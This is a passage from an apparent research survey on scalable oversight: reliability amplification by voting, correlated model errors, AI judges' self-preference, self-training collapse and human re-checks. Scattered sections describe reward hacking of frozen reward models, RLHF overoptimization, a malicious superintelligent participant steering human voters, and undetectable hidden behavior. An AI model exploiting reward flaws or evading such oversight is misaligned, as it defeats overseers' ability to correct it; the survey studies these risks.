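Agreement can still give a rough idea of accuracy under favorable assumptions. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p, two researchers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% then means that each is right about 62% of the time, an informativeness of about 0.24. If the researchers share a bias, such as a preference for fashionable methods, their accuracy could be lower at the same rate of agreement.

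The recorded discussions suggest some reasons why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or better preparation might fix these problems. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighted or combined importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so there may be no single correct choice.

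The researchers spent only 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another 60 minutes discussing them. One commenter on the LessWrong posting of *TASTE* doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion under such conditions. Agreement might well be higher if the researchers studied each proposal for a week, but that would take too long for a training process that needs thousands of judgments.

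### Which tasks lose the most information

The size of a task is a poor guide to how well people can judge it. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers takes thousands of steps, but a child can check each one. Experts can barely agree on which of two research proposals is better, even though a proposal takes only minutes to read.

It matters more whether the person can check the answer without relying on the assistant. Human judgment clearly added something on the math questions, where people could redo a calculation. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment could use the internet, but often lacked the background to recognize evidence against GPT-4's answer. An outside source helps only if the person can find the relevant part and understand it.

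The value of human judgment also depends on whether the person or the model is better at the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Oversight of advanced systems is by definition the second case, unless people keep some knowledge that the models lack. The recursive self-critiquing results are a partial exception, since people improved on a stronger model's answers when they could compare two of those answers.

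Human judgment also becomes less informative when mistakes leave no visible sign. People caught GPT-3.5 when it contradicted itself, and they did better when they had seen arguments for both answers. If a model makes the same mistake every time, people see neither contradictions nor arguments for the other answer. When the parts of a plan are each sound but don't fit together, someone who sees only one part has no reason to object.

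Measuring how much information has been lost also gets harder as tasks grow. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires answers already known to be right or wrong. A transit authority could insert errors into last year's ridership figures and count how many its reviewers catch, but that wouldn't show how many they would catch in a forecast for 2040.

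## Whether redundancy can correct an unreliable human judge

When a judge occasionally makes random mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Engineers can use the same method to get reliable results from unreliable computer parts. In 2016, Paul Christiano worked out how the idea might apply to amplification. Voting can remove most random mistakes, but not the ones that every voter makes.

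### How failures multiply

Christiano starts with a team that combines ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad. If one bad decision is enough to spoil the result, the result is bad about 10% of the time. Suppose a new model then copies the team exactly, including its failures, and the next team combines ten of that model's decisions. If failures are independent, the second team's result is bad 63% of the time, and the third team's more than 99.9% of the time. More reliable initial decisions only delay this by a few rounds. If each original decision has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, the sixth team's result is still bad 63% of the time.

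Real teams may be less fragile. In the 2018 shortest-path task, for example, H could catch some of X's bad replies by looking up a single link. But when nobody can make such a check, mistakes in the answers to subquestions carry over to the final answer.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which turns a model that usually works into one that is more reliable but somewhat less capable. He considers it necessary if models learn by imitating the team. Models that learn from rewards already have some of this protection. If the overseer gives the wrong reward 1% of the time, on a scale from 0 to 1, an action's average reward changes by at most 0.01, so a very bad action still scores well below a good one. He adds that voting may be necessary even for these models, because training is never perfectly precise.

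### Three copies and a vote

In the simplest version, three copies of the model discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Let ε be the chance that any one copy is bad. If the copies fail independently, at least two of the three are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. With ε at 1%, that is about 0.03%, and Christiano accepts that the group will fail in those cases. Exactly one copy is bad nearly 3% of the time, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good copies can recognize each other's proposals as good. If they can't, and the group chooses at random, the overall chance of a bad decision is still about 1%. If they always can, it falls to about 0.03%. At best, voting therefore reduces the chance of failure from ε to about 3ε².

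That would offset the multiplication of failures if the first model is reliable enough. Starting from a 1% failure rate, a perfect vote lowers the rate to 0.03%, and combining ten such decisions raises it to only 0.3%. The next round starts from 0.3% and lowers the rate further. Starting from 5%, however, the vote lowers the rate to 0.7%, but combining ten decisions raises it to 7%, and another round raises it to 13%. The break-even point in this example is a starting failure rate of about 3.5%.

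### The price in capability

Voting makes the model less capable, because time that each copy spends discussing and criticizing proposals is time it can't spend on its own. Christiano therefore asks whether a developer who alternates between the two procedures can come out ahead on both capability and reliability. His condition is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Here Δ′ is the capability that one round of capability amplification adds, and R′ is the factor by which that round increases the chance of failure. Δ is the capability that one round of voting removes, and R is the factor by which that round reduces the chance of failure.

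To restore the reliability lost in one round of capability amplification, a developer needs log R′ / log R rounds of voting, each of which reduces capability by Δ. The cycle is worthwhile only if Δ′ exceeds the total capability lost to voting, which rearranges to the condition above. For example, suppose amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes failure ten times as likely, while each round of voting removes 1 unit. If a round makes failure ten times less likely, one round restores the original reliability and leaves a net gain of 2 units. If a round only halves the chance of failure, restoring reliability takes about 3.3 rounds, which remove more than the 3 units gained.

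If the copies can always recognize good proposals, R grows as failures get rarer, so the condition is easy to meet once ε is small. Christiano expects recognition to be imperfect, in which case R may stay fixed. He considers it "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing" that a procedure meeting the condition exists. He had no measurements of any of the four quantities, and capability has no obvious unit.

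### The limit set by whoever takes the vote

Christiano also notes that the reliability of the human and of the training procedure limits how reliable the system can become. John von Neumann's 1952 analysis of computer circuits built from parts that sometimes give the wrong output shows how such a limit works. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reviews his analysis and extends later work on it.

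One of von Neumann's parts takes three yes-or-no inputs and reports the majority, but with probability δ it reports the opposite. If each input is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

δ + (1 − 2δ)(3a² − 2a³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. The part's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the output matches it, or if the majority is right and the output is the opposite.

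If the vote-taker errs 1% of the time and each of three voters errs 10% of the time, the result is wrong about 3.7% of the time. Taking a vote among three such results lowers the error to 1.4%, and a third round, which requires 27 of the original voters in total, lowers it to just under 1.1%. With further rounds the error settles at about 1.03%. It can't go below 1%, because the last vote-taker still errs 1% of the time. If the voters are wrong only 0.5% of the time, a vote doubles the error to about 1%.

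The limit rises faster than the vote-taker's own error rate:

| Vote-taker's error rate | Error rate after many repeated votes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16.7% (one in six) or more | 50%, the same as a coin toss |

These figures apply to any voters who are right more than half the time. When the vote-taker errs one time in six or more, the result of a vote is less reliable than a single voter. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no other arrangement of three-input parts can tolerate an error rate that high, at least in circuits where each part passes its output to only one other. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to parts with any odd number of inputs. Under their formula, the limit is about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven, so larger votes can tolerate a less reliable vote-taker.

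A computer can count votes with practically no errors, but somebody first has to judge which answers amount to the same thing, since two answers to a hard question are rarely identical. If three assistants each submit a ten-page assessment of a transit plan, the person who decides what most of them recommend is an unreliable part in von Neumann's sense. Distillation can also add errors after the vote, since the new model may not copy the result perfectly.

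### Agreement and unequal abilities

Voting on a yes-or-no question is simple because all the voters who are right give the same answer. Open-ended questions can have many good answers. Christiano imagines a model that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of the model that pick different good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, the bad answer looks like any other, and voting can't reduce the chance of failure below 1%.

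Longer tasks are harder still. Suppose three planners each have a sound design for a bus network, and they vote on the network one route at a time. Once the group has chosen one planner's first route, only that planner knows how the other routes were meant to connect to it. If she then makes a serious mistake, her colleagues can't take over. Christiano therefore requires the copies to agree on a shared plan that the others could follow if one failed.

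The participants must also be about equally capable. If a bad participant argues for a poor proposal but is no cleverer than the others, the others have a fair chance of seeing through the argument. A much cleverer participant could steer the others toward whichever of their own proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Christiano thinks two humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably fail to reach a good decision, even though they outnumber it.

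It is natural to assume that copies of a single model have roughly equal ability. That assumption is harder to defend for a person working with several AI assistants, because amplification and recursive reward modeling are supposed to produce assistants that are better than the person at much of the work. In that case, giving the person one vote among several adds little protection, and giving the person the deciding vote makes the result depend on an unreliable vote-taker again.

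### Mistakes that every voter makes

Christiano's calculation assumes that the model is good with probability 1 − ε and bad with probability ε, whatever the question. A commenter on his proposal pointed out that if the model is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes failure on those questions even more likely.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It is wrong 1% of the time on 90 of them and 80% of the time on the other 10, which involve a common misconception. A majority vote of three copies cuts the error rate on the 90 questions from 1% to 0.03%, but raises it on the other 10 from 80% to about 90%. The overall error rate barely changes, from 8.9% to 9.0%, and each wrong answer now has the support of at least two copies. If the model is always wrong about the misconception, all three copies give the same wrong answer.

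The commenter suggested that Christiano had a narrower kind of failure in mind, in which a model stops cooperating honestly whatever the question. Christiano treats failures caused by particular inputs as a separate problem, that of attacks on simple questions. The commenter then asked why a model would ever fail at random in this all-or-nothing way, and the same doubt applies to a human judge. A colleague would probably notice if a tired judge misread a figure, but colleagues with the same training won't catch a mistaken assumption shared by everyone who studied the subject.

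In Shi and colleagues' trial, majority votes of three people still had low accuracy on questions the model had gotten wrong. All three had help from the same model, so one mistake could mislead all of them.

Using different AI models as voters would help if they made different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

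k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes are independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance, so k is 0 if they match on 82% and 1 if they match on 100%. The researchers' own measure works similarly, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

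Shared mistakes can make a majority vote much less reliable. If three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three models share half their mistakes and make the rest independently, k is about 0.47 and the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more models that share those same mistakes could not bring the error below 5%.

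Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and measured how similar each one was to the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The researchers warn that this could undermine juries of several AI models. The questions were multiple-choice and the models are about two years old, so the study is only indirect evidence about how today's models would do on open-ended work.

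Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge from a different developer may therefore still overlook errors that it tends to make itself.

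Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce a model's bias toward its own work and can increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). This bias matters most when a person's proposal competes with those of several copies of a model, because the copies may approve each other's proposals and outvote the person even when the person is right.

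Differences between a judge and a model can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' original mistakes were less alike. On those tasks, the smaller model's labels could supply information the larger model lacked. A human judge who is less accurate than the model might help in the same way, although the experiment included no people.

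### Yudkowsky's objection to imperfect imitation

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long critique of Christiano's approach, along with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky liked the idea that a model that exactly imitates a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he worried about how quickly this guarantee would weaken if the imitation were imperfect.

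Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on the kind of imperfection. A copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe. But if the developers know only that people can't tell the model from a human, they have no protection against harmful behavior that people can't detect. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. People can easily check that it works, but it is much harder to check that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send hidden radio signals.

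He also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than doing a task well. For example, building a Go program that beats a particular master is easier than building one whose style scholars can't tell from the master's. A model able to imitate people closely enough might therefore be dangerously powerful before amplification had done anything to make it safe.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach didn't depend on it. He expected imperfect imitations to make many mistakes, and wanted those mistakes to make the system less competent but not harmful. To do this, he proposed having a more capable overseer examine how the weaker model reached its answers, and searching for situations where the model would behave especially badly. He regarded both as hard unsolved problems, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either turned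 out to be impossible.

If Yudkowsky is right, voting among copies doesn't help much, because they all come from the same imperfect training. He also argued that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole, since a large group could carry out a harmful calculation that none of its members understood, even if every member voted honestly for each step. Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on such a guarantee. He wanted to start with models that weren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them only in ways that didn't introduce a harmful goal.

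Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed redundancy on a much larger scale. As Yudkowsky understood it, developers would train a million different models to predict what a person would do, in the hope that at least one was honest. Whenever the models disagreed, the developers would check what a real person did and gradually discard the dishonest models. A single honest model could survive because the person's actual behavior, rather than a vote, would settle each disagreement. Christiano said this was only one possible approach and that he had become pessimistic about it, partly because even a million models might not be enough. He agreed that making the system a million times slower would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost as bad.

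### The Farlamp project

Christiano considered accumulating errors a possible reason to give up on amplification. In 2018, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail, and *Prize for probable problems* lists errors that amplification makes worse among the obstacles that might "totally kill" it. One commenter suggested testing whether AlphaZero's training would become unstable if a fallible judge whom the program could influence replaced the rules of the game.

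Richard Möhn planned a similar test using the code from the 2018 amplification experiment, in which H was a program that made no mistakes in its look-ups. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he planned to introduce overseer failures and measure how they affected the system's overall failure rate. He also planned to adapt the code to learn from rewards, where Christiano expected some protection against occasional failures. He wanted to find out whether amplification always needs a separate procedure such as voting.

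Möhn's first report covered a very small model on easy tasks. Encouragingly, the model learned to be more reliable than the team that supervised it. This is plausible when mistakes are random. If a team gives the right answer to a certain kind of question nine times out of ten and various wrong answers otherwise, a model that learns the most common answer will do better than the team. But if the team makes the same mistake every time, the model will learn that mistake. Möhn wrote that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of errors in the experiments.

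Möhn got no further than these early experiments. Christiano had funded nine months of his work, but as Möhn explains in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), the results weren't clearly good enough to justify more funding, and two other funds rejected his applications. He left the field in March 2020.

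## Whether periodic human re-checks stop errors from accumulating

A vote among copies of a model can't remove mistakes that all the copies share, so removing them requires information from outside the chain. In 2018, Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate in recursive reward modeling. They suggested reducing these errors by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them, but they tested neither idea.

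An experiment with Atari games shows what can happen when outside feedback stops. Researchers froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game plummeted, because the agent found loopholes in the reward model and nobody corrected them. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend collecting feedback throughout training, so that the user can notice and fix such loopholes.

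### Four kinds of re-check

Suppose the chain of portrait classifiers has reached 1950. The developers could label a few hundred photographs from that year and train the current classifier on them. They could instead check the classifier's pseudolabels and discard the wrong ones before the next classifier trains on the rest. A person or system that accepts or rejects outputs in this way is a verifier. The developers could also go back to an earlier classifier they trust. Or they could do an audit, which means labeling some photographs only to measure accuracy. An audit can give them a reason to stop, but it doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

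New labels can teach the model an answer it would never have produced, whereas filtering can only choose among the answers it does produce. Going back to an earlier model removes every error introduced since then, but also everything useful learned in that time.

Iterated amplification already collects new human input in every round. But the human, H, builds each answer from replies by the model, X, so H's answers can't serve as independent ground truth for checking X. A true re-check would need answers established without X's help.

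### A simple model of error growth

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. In each round, a check removes a share q of the existing errors, training multiplies the remaining errors by a factor β, and new errors add δ:

e(next) = β(1 − q)e + δ

Suppose each round multiplies the existing error rate by β = 1.2 and adds δ = 0.01. Without checks, a model that starts with no errors has an error rate of 26% after ten rounds. If a check in each round removes half the errors, the rate settles at 2.5%, because 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.025. If each check removes only a tenth of the errors, the rate keeps growing, reaching 14% after ten rounds and 46% after twenty.

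The error stays bounded only if β(1 − q) is below 1, which here means that each check must remove more than a sixth of the errors. If q is 0.2, only a little above that threshold, the error settles as high as 25%. Checking less often also raises the error. Checks that remove half the errors keep it bounded if they happen every third round, although it climbs to about 27% before each check. If they happen every fourth round, the error grows without limit.

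Some errors are invisible to the person checking, such as those that follow from an assumption the person shares, so q is 0 for them. If these errors add 0.005 per round, they reach about 0.13 after ten rounds, no matter how frequent the checks are. If visible errors also add 0.005 per round and each check removes half of them, the visible error settles at 0.0125. Reviewers would then find mistakes in just over 1% of the outputs, although about 14% were wrong.

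Some of the model's assumptions are generous. For example, q is fixed in the model, but training that rewards approval can favor the kinds of error reviewers miss, so q may fall over time. Reviewers may also change right answers to wrong ones, which adds to δ. For real systems, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that nobody has established how much outside information a training loop needs to keep improving.

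### Self-training without outside checks

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied training with no outside checks. They had a math-specialized language model answer each problem 32 times and treated the most common answer as correct. The model received a reward of 1 for each attempt that matched that answer and 0 for each that didn't.

At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on separate tests. But on the hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned a nearly perfect reward because the 32 attempts always agreed. Training on the true answers kept gradually improving accuracy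 past the point where this method collapsed.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a mathematical reason. If the reward goes to whichever answer the model is most likely to give, training drives the probability of that answer toward 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. Continued self-training would push the wrong answer toward 100% and the right one toward zero, destroying the useful information the model had about the right answer.

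Other experiments have had similar results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, every model failed in some way except one specialized in math, which stayed stable only with majority votes. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report that two math models' average scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of self-training. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors in the pseudolabels. But self-training doesn't always collapse, and according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

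An audit can prevent the worst outcome. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the hardest set, about 174 problems, and used their true answers to monitor the model's accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so stopping when it peaked on the held-back problems preserved most of the gain on all of them. The audit did not raise the peak, though, because it gave the model nothing new to learn from.

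*RecurSE* (2026) builds a similar audit into the training of AI judges, which grade other systems' work against written criteria. The method continually compares the judge's verdicts with a small set of human-verified ones and stops training before the judge gets worse. The paper also recommends periodic human spot checks for medical and legal uses.

Both audits assume that performance on the audited cases reflects performance elsewhere, which becomes doubtful if the system being trained can adapt to the audit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a general limit for programs that propose changes to themselves: no test that always finishes can both accept every improvement and reject every other change. The paper counts occasional human checks among the restrictions that make guarantees possible, but leaves open how fast errors can grow when the system adapts to the schedule of those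 checks.

### Going back to an earlier model

Shafayat and colleagues also tried generating all the pseudolabels with the original model, before any self-training. The labels then stayed fixed during training, so the model could no longer earn rewards by changing them. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy.

Researchers had already found a similar benefit in test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps adjusting to the unlabeled images it receives in use. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose distortions changed smoothly, much as fog might turn to rain. All but one of the methods, including some with safeguards against this kind of decline, eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted.

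Their remedy was to restore the classifier's original weights after every 1,000 adjustments. This simple method averaged 37.9% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 35.5% for the best rival and 20.5% without adaptation. The best rival had avoided collapse in the main tests, but with a different type of network its accuracy fell to 38.5% on one benchmark, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with periodic resets.

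Many adaptation methods use a gentler safeguard than a reset, in which a "teacher" model supplies the pseudolabels and its weights are a running average of the "student" model's weights. After each step, a typical teacher keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the student. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that this only delays the accumulation of errors. The original model's share of the teacher after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The rest comes from past students and carries their errors.

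Sójka and colleagues compared this averaging teacher with a fixed one. On a standard sequence of distorted images repeated 20 times, one version of the method was 7.9% accurate with the averaging teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one. A classifier that never adapted was 18.0% accurate. The averaging teacher sometimes did better on short sequences, which helps explain why the problem didn't show up in earlier tests.

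Other methods now outperform resetting on a fixed schedule. In *RDumb++*, Mishra (2026) gained two to three percentage points by resetting when the classifier's outputs showed signs of drift. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) describes an adaptive method that did better than periodic resets at every frequency tested.

None of these methods uses human labels after the start. They work because the original classifier remains a good starting point, however late in the stream a reset happens. Gradual domain adaptation is meant for cases where the original classifier is a poor starting point. In Kumar and colleagues' test with rotated digits, self-training did well only in small steps. A reset near the end of such a chain would undo the earlier steps that the classifier needed to reach the target. In iterated amplification, the original X answers at random,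 so developers could only go back to a copy of X from a later round, which would contain every mistake X had learned by then.

### New labels while the task changes

New labels can correct a model without discarding what it has learned. In *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier that receives drifting data one example at a time and can obtain true labels for a few that it selects.

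Their method uses two models. One learns only from the true labels it requests, in large steps, and supplies pseudolabels for everything else. The other learns in small steps from the pseudolabels and the true labels, and makes the actual predictions. The chance of asking for a label is

σ / (σ + |H|)

where |H| measures how far the example is from the decision boundary, and σ controls how often the system asks. With σ at 0.1, the system always asks about an example exactly on the boundary, asks half the time at a distance of 0.1, and asks only 10% of the time at 0.9.

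Zhou and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total extra loss compared with using the best possible classifier at each moment. They prove that for any method that never requests labels, some pattern of drift makes regret grow in proportion to the number of examples, T, so the average loss per example never approaches the best possible. With their method, if the classes are cleanly separable and the total drift is limited, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from constant factors. A stream 1,000 times as long then allows only about 100 times as much regret, so the average loss per example gets closer to the best possible. Even a method given every label can't guarantee a slower rate.

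This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' proof that self-training alone can keep the error at zero, because that proof assumes a limit on how far any single example can move. Zhou and colleagues limit only how much of the data changes, so classes can trade places. New labels matter most when the assumptions about drift are weak.

On the portraits, the method was 93.7% accurate with 3.8% of the labels, compared with 94.0% for a standard method that used all of them.

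| Method | Portraits | Rotated MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 94.0% | 88.1% |
| Some labels, chosen by uncertainty, with self-training | 93.7% | 86.8% |
| Some labels, chosen at random, with self-training | 92.7% | 84.9% |
| Some labels, chosen by uncertainty, without self-training | 91.8% | 81.7% |

The methods that used some labels used 3.8% of the labels on the portraits and 6.4% on the digits. The accuracy figures cover the whole stream, so they aren't comparable with the 84% that gradual self-training reached on the final portraits. In the experiment, both self-training and the choice of labels helped.

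Requesting labels for uncertain examples works less well against systematic errors. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a whole group of portraits, the system will rarely select them for labeling. Random checks would find such a group sooner, though they would use more labels on portraits the classifier already gets right. The experiment also used only correct labels, whereas a person supervising a task like the transit plan may be unsure about the same cases as the model and wrong about some cases where the model is confident.

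*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines a process closer to recursive reward modeling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reward modeling to a language model. In the iterated version, developers repeatedly collect new feedback on the latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Overoptimization happens when the language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model.

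In a controlled benchmark where the true preferences were known, overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward model came closer to those preferences, though the improvements got smaller over time. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was reliable but limited how far it could develop. Models that weren't restarted this way often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with the updated reward model, so new feedback can correct the reward model without correcting the language model trained on it.

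### A small pool of human examples in self-play

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a small pool of human examples can keep a self-training system on course. The system, R-Few, extends the earlier R-Zero, in which two copies of a language model train together. The "Challenger" writes questions and the "Solver" answers them. The Challenger's reward is highest for valid questions that the Solver gets right about half the time, and the Solver is rewarded for matching the answer it gives most often.

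R-Few adds a 1% or 5% sample (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a dataset of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. The Challenger sees between zero and five of these examples before writing a question. The Solver trains on both the Challenger's questions and the human examples, with extra weight on the human examples. It uses only questions from either set that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

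The larger of the two models they tested, with 8 billion parameters, had these average scores on nine tests of math and general reasoning:

| Training | Human data or documents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | None | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 1% of WebInstruct | 55.1 |
| SPICE | A collection of documents | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All of WebInstruct | 56.0 |
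| R-Few | 5% of WebInstruct | 56.7 |

R-Few also seemed to prevent some of the drift in R-Zero. A measure of how varied R-Zero's questions were fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later rose, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long, which made them look more varied and harder without requiring deeper reasoning. With R-Few's human examples, the questions got harder while their variety and length stayed about the same.

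This is encouraging, but R-Few never checks the current model's outputs. The human examples come from a fixed pool, and the Solver still earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority answer on the questions the Challenger invents. If the majority answer is wrong, the human examples don't correct it directly.

Part of the gain may also come from training on more good data. When the researchers drew the human examples from a single subject, the examples generally helped most on questions in that subject, as they would if the model were learning their content. The results for SPICE, a rival method that writes questions from documents and takes the answers from the text, also fit this explanation. SPICE beat the version of R-Few that used 1% of the data, and on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters it beat both versions, scoring 51.4 against 49.9 and 50.7. Information from outside the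 loop seems to help, but it doesn't have to come from human-labeled examples.

The Solver trained for only 100 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues observed collapse after at least 400. Their setup was different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a 100-step run is too short to show whether the human examples prevent a later collapse or only postpone it. The tests also had definite answers, unlike a choice between transit plans.

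*TraPO* (2025) uses labeled examples more like a re-check. It compares how the model's performance changes during training on labeled and unlabeled problems, and trains on the pseudolabels of unlabeled problems where the pattern is similar. With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled problems, it reached an average accuracy of 42.6%, while the best method without labels reached 38.3% with 45,000 problems. The labels help both as training data and as a way to select which of its own answers the model learns from.

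### Filtering with a perfect verifier

With filtering, a verifier who can recognize a right answer may be enough to stop errors from accumulating, even if hardly anyone can produce one. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. In each round of its procedure, the model attempts every question several times, and a quality check keeps the correct answers. Questions with no correct answer go to an outside source, such as a group of people. Only a small share of that source's answers has to be right, and the model trains on them unchecked.

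They prove that the model still ends up answering almost every question correctly. Let b be the share of the outside answers that are right and ε the error rate the developers will accept. With a suitable weight on the outside answers, the number of rounds needed is at most about

(log(2/ε) + 2) / b + 1

If 10% of the outside answers are right, 58 rounds are enough to reach 95% accuracy. If only 1% are right, it takes 570. The model must also attempt each question many times per round, about 170 times in the 58-round case with 7,000 questions.

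The procedure works because a correct outside answer gives the model some chance of producing that answer itself. Once it does, the quality check keeps the answer in the training data, while rejecting the model's wrong answers. This requires a check that is never wrong, which Amin and colleagues assume throughout. They also assume that the model can reproduce its training data exactly. If the outside source has no right answers to the hardest questions, b is zero for them and the proof no longer applies. Amin and colleagues expect people left with only the hard questions to do much worse, but argue that a better model can help, for example by producing nearly correct drafts for people to fix. Amplification also depends on the hope that models can help people answer questions that are too hard for them alone.

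They tested the idea on a small language model, using math word problems for schoolchildren. The model initially scored 21.9%, but fell to 15.3% after five rounds of training on its own unfiltered answers. With filtering, it reached 37.1%, and adding outside answers raised that to 44.6%. On a set of programming problems, however, adding outside answers barely improved on filtering alone, raising the score from 32.0% to 32.8%.

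The outside answers came from another copy of the original model, not from people. The program passed on that copy's correct answers whenever there were any. The experiment therefore used the answer key twice, once to filter the model's own answers and once to select the outside ones.

Even a perfect answer key can miss errors in the steps leading to an answer. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) warns that these errors can compound from round to round. A student who makes two mistakes that cancel out gets the right answer, and a filter that looks only at answers would keep the faulty method as an example. The paper proposes checking the reasoning as well.

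### Filtering with a biased verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, drop the assumption of a perfect verifier. They study a simple statistical model in which each output y depends on known inputs x through a set of unknown numbers θ*, plus random noise:

y = xᵀθ* + noise

A generator first estimates θ* from a small amount of real data. In each round, it uses its current estimate to produce artificial examples, the verifier accepts some of them, and the generator re-estimates θ* from the accepted examples alone. The verifier has its own estimate of θ*, called θc, and accepts an example if y is close enough to the value that θc would give. It outputs only yes or no, not θc. Its bias is the distance between θc and θ*, and its strictness is how close y has to be.

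In a made-up example, a generator and a verifier each estimate a number whose true value is 10. The verifier's estimate is 11, and the generator's first estimate is 8. The generator produces values scattered around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts those between 9 and 13. The accepted values average about 9.5, which becomes the generator's new estimate. Its next two estimates are 10.0 and 10.3. The generator is almost exactly right after two rounds, but its estimate keeps rising because the verifier still rejects more low values than high ones. It stops rising only at 11, where the verifier rejects equally many on both sides.

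A stricter verifier that accepts only values between 10 and 12 would bring the estimate to about 10.8 in two rounds, but the estimate would still end at 11. Strictness changes how fast the generator approaches the verifier's belief, but it doesn't change the final estimate.

Yi and colleagues prove this for any number of unknowns. After k rounds, the average squared distance between the generator's estimate and the verifier's belief is at most

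ρ²ᵏD₀ + pσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / nⱼ

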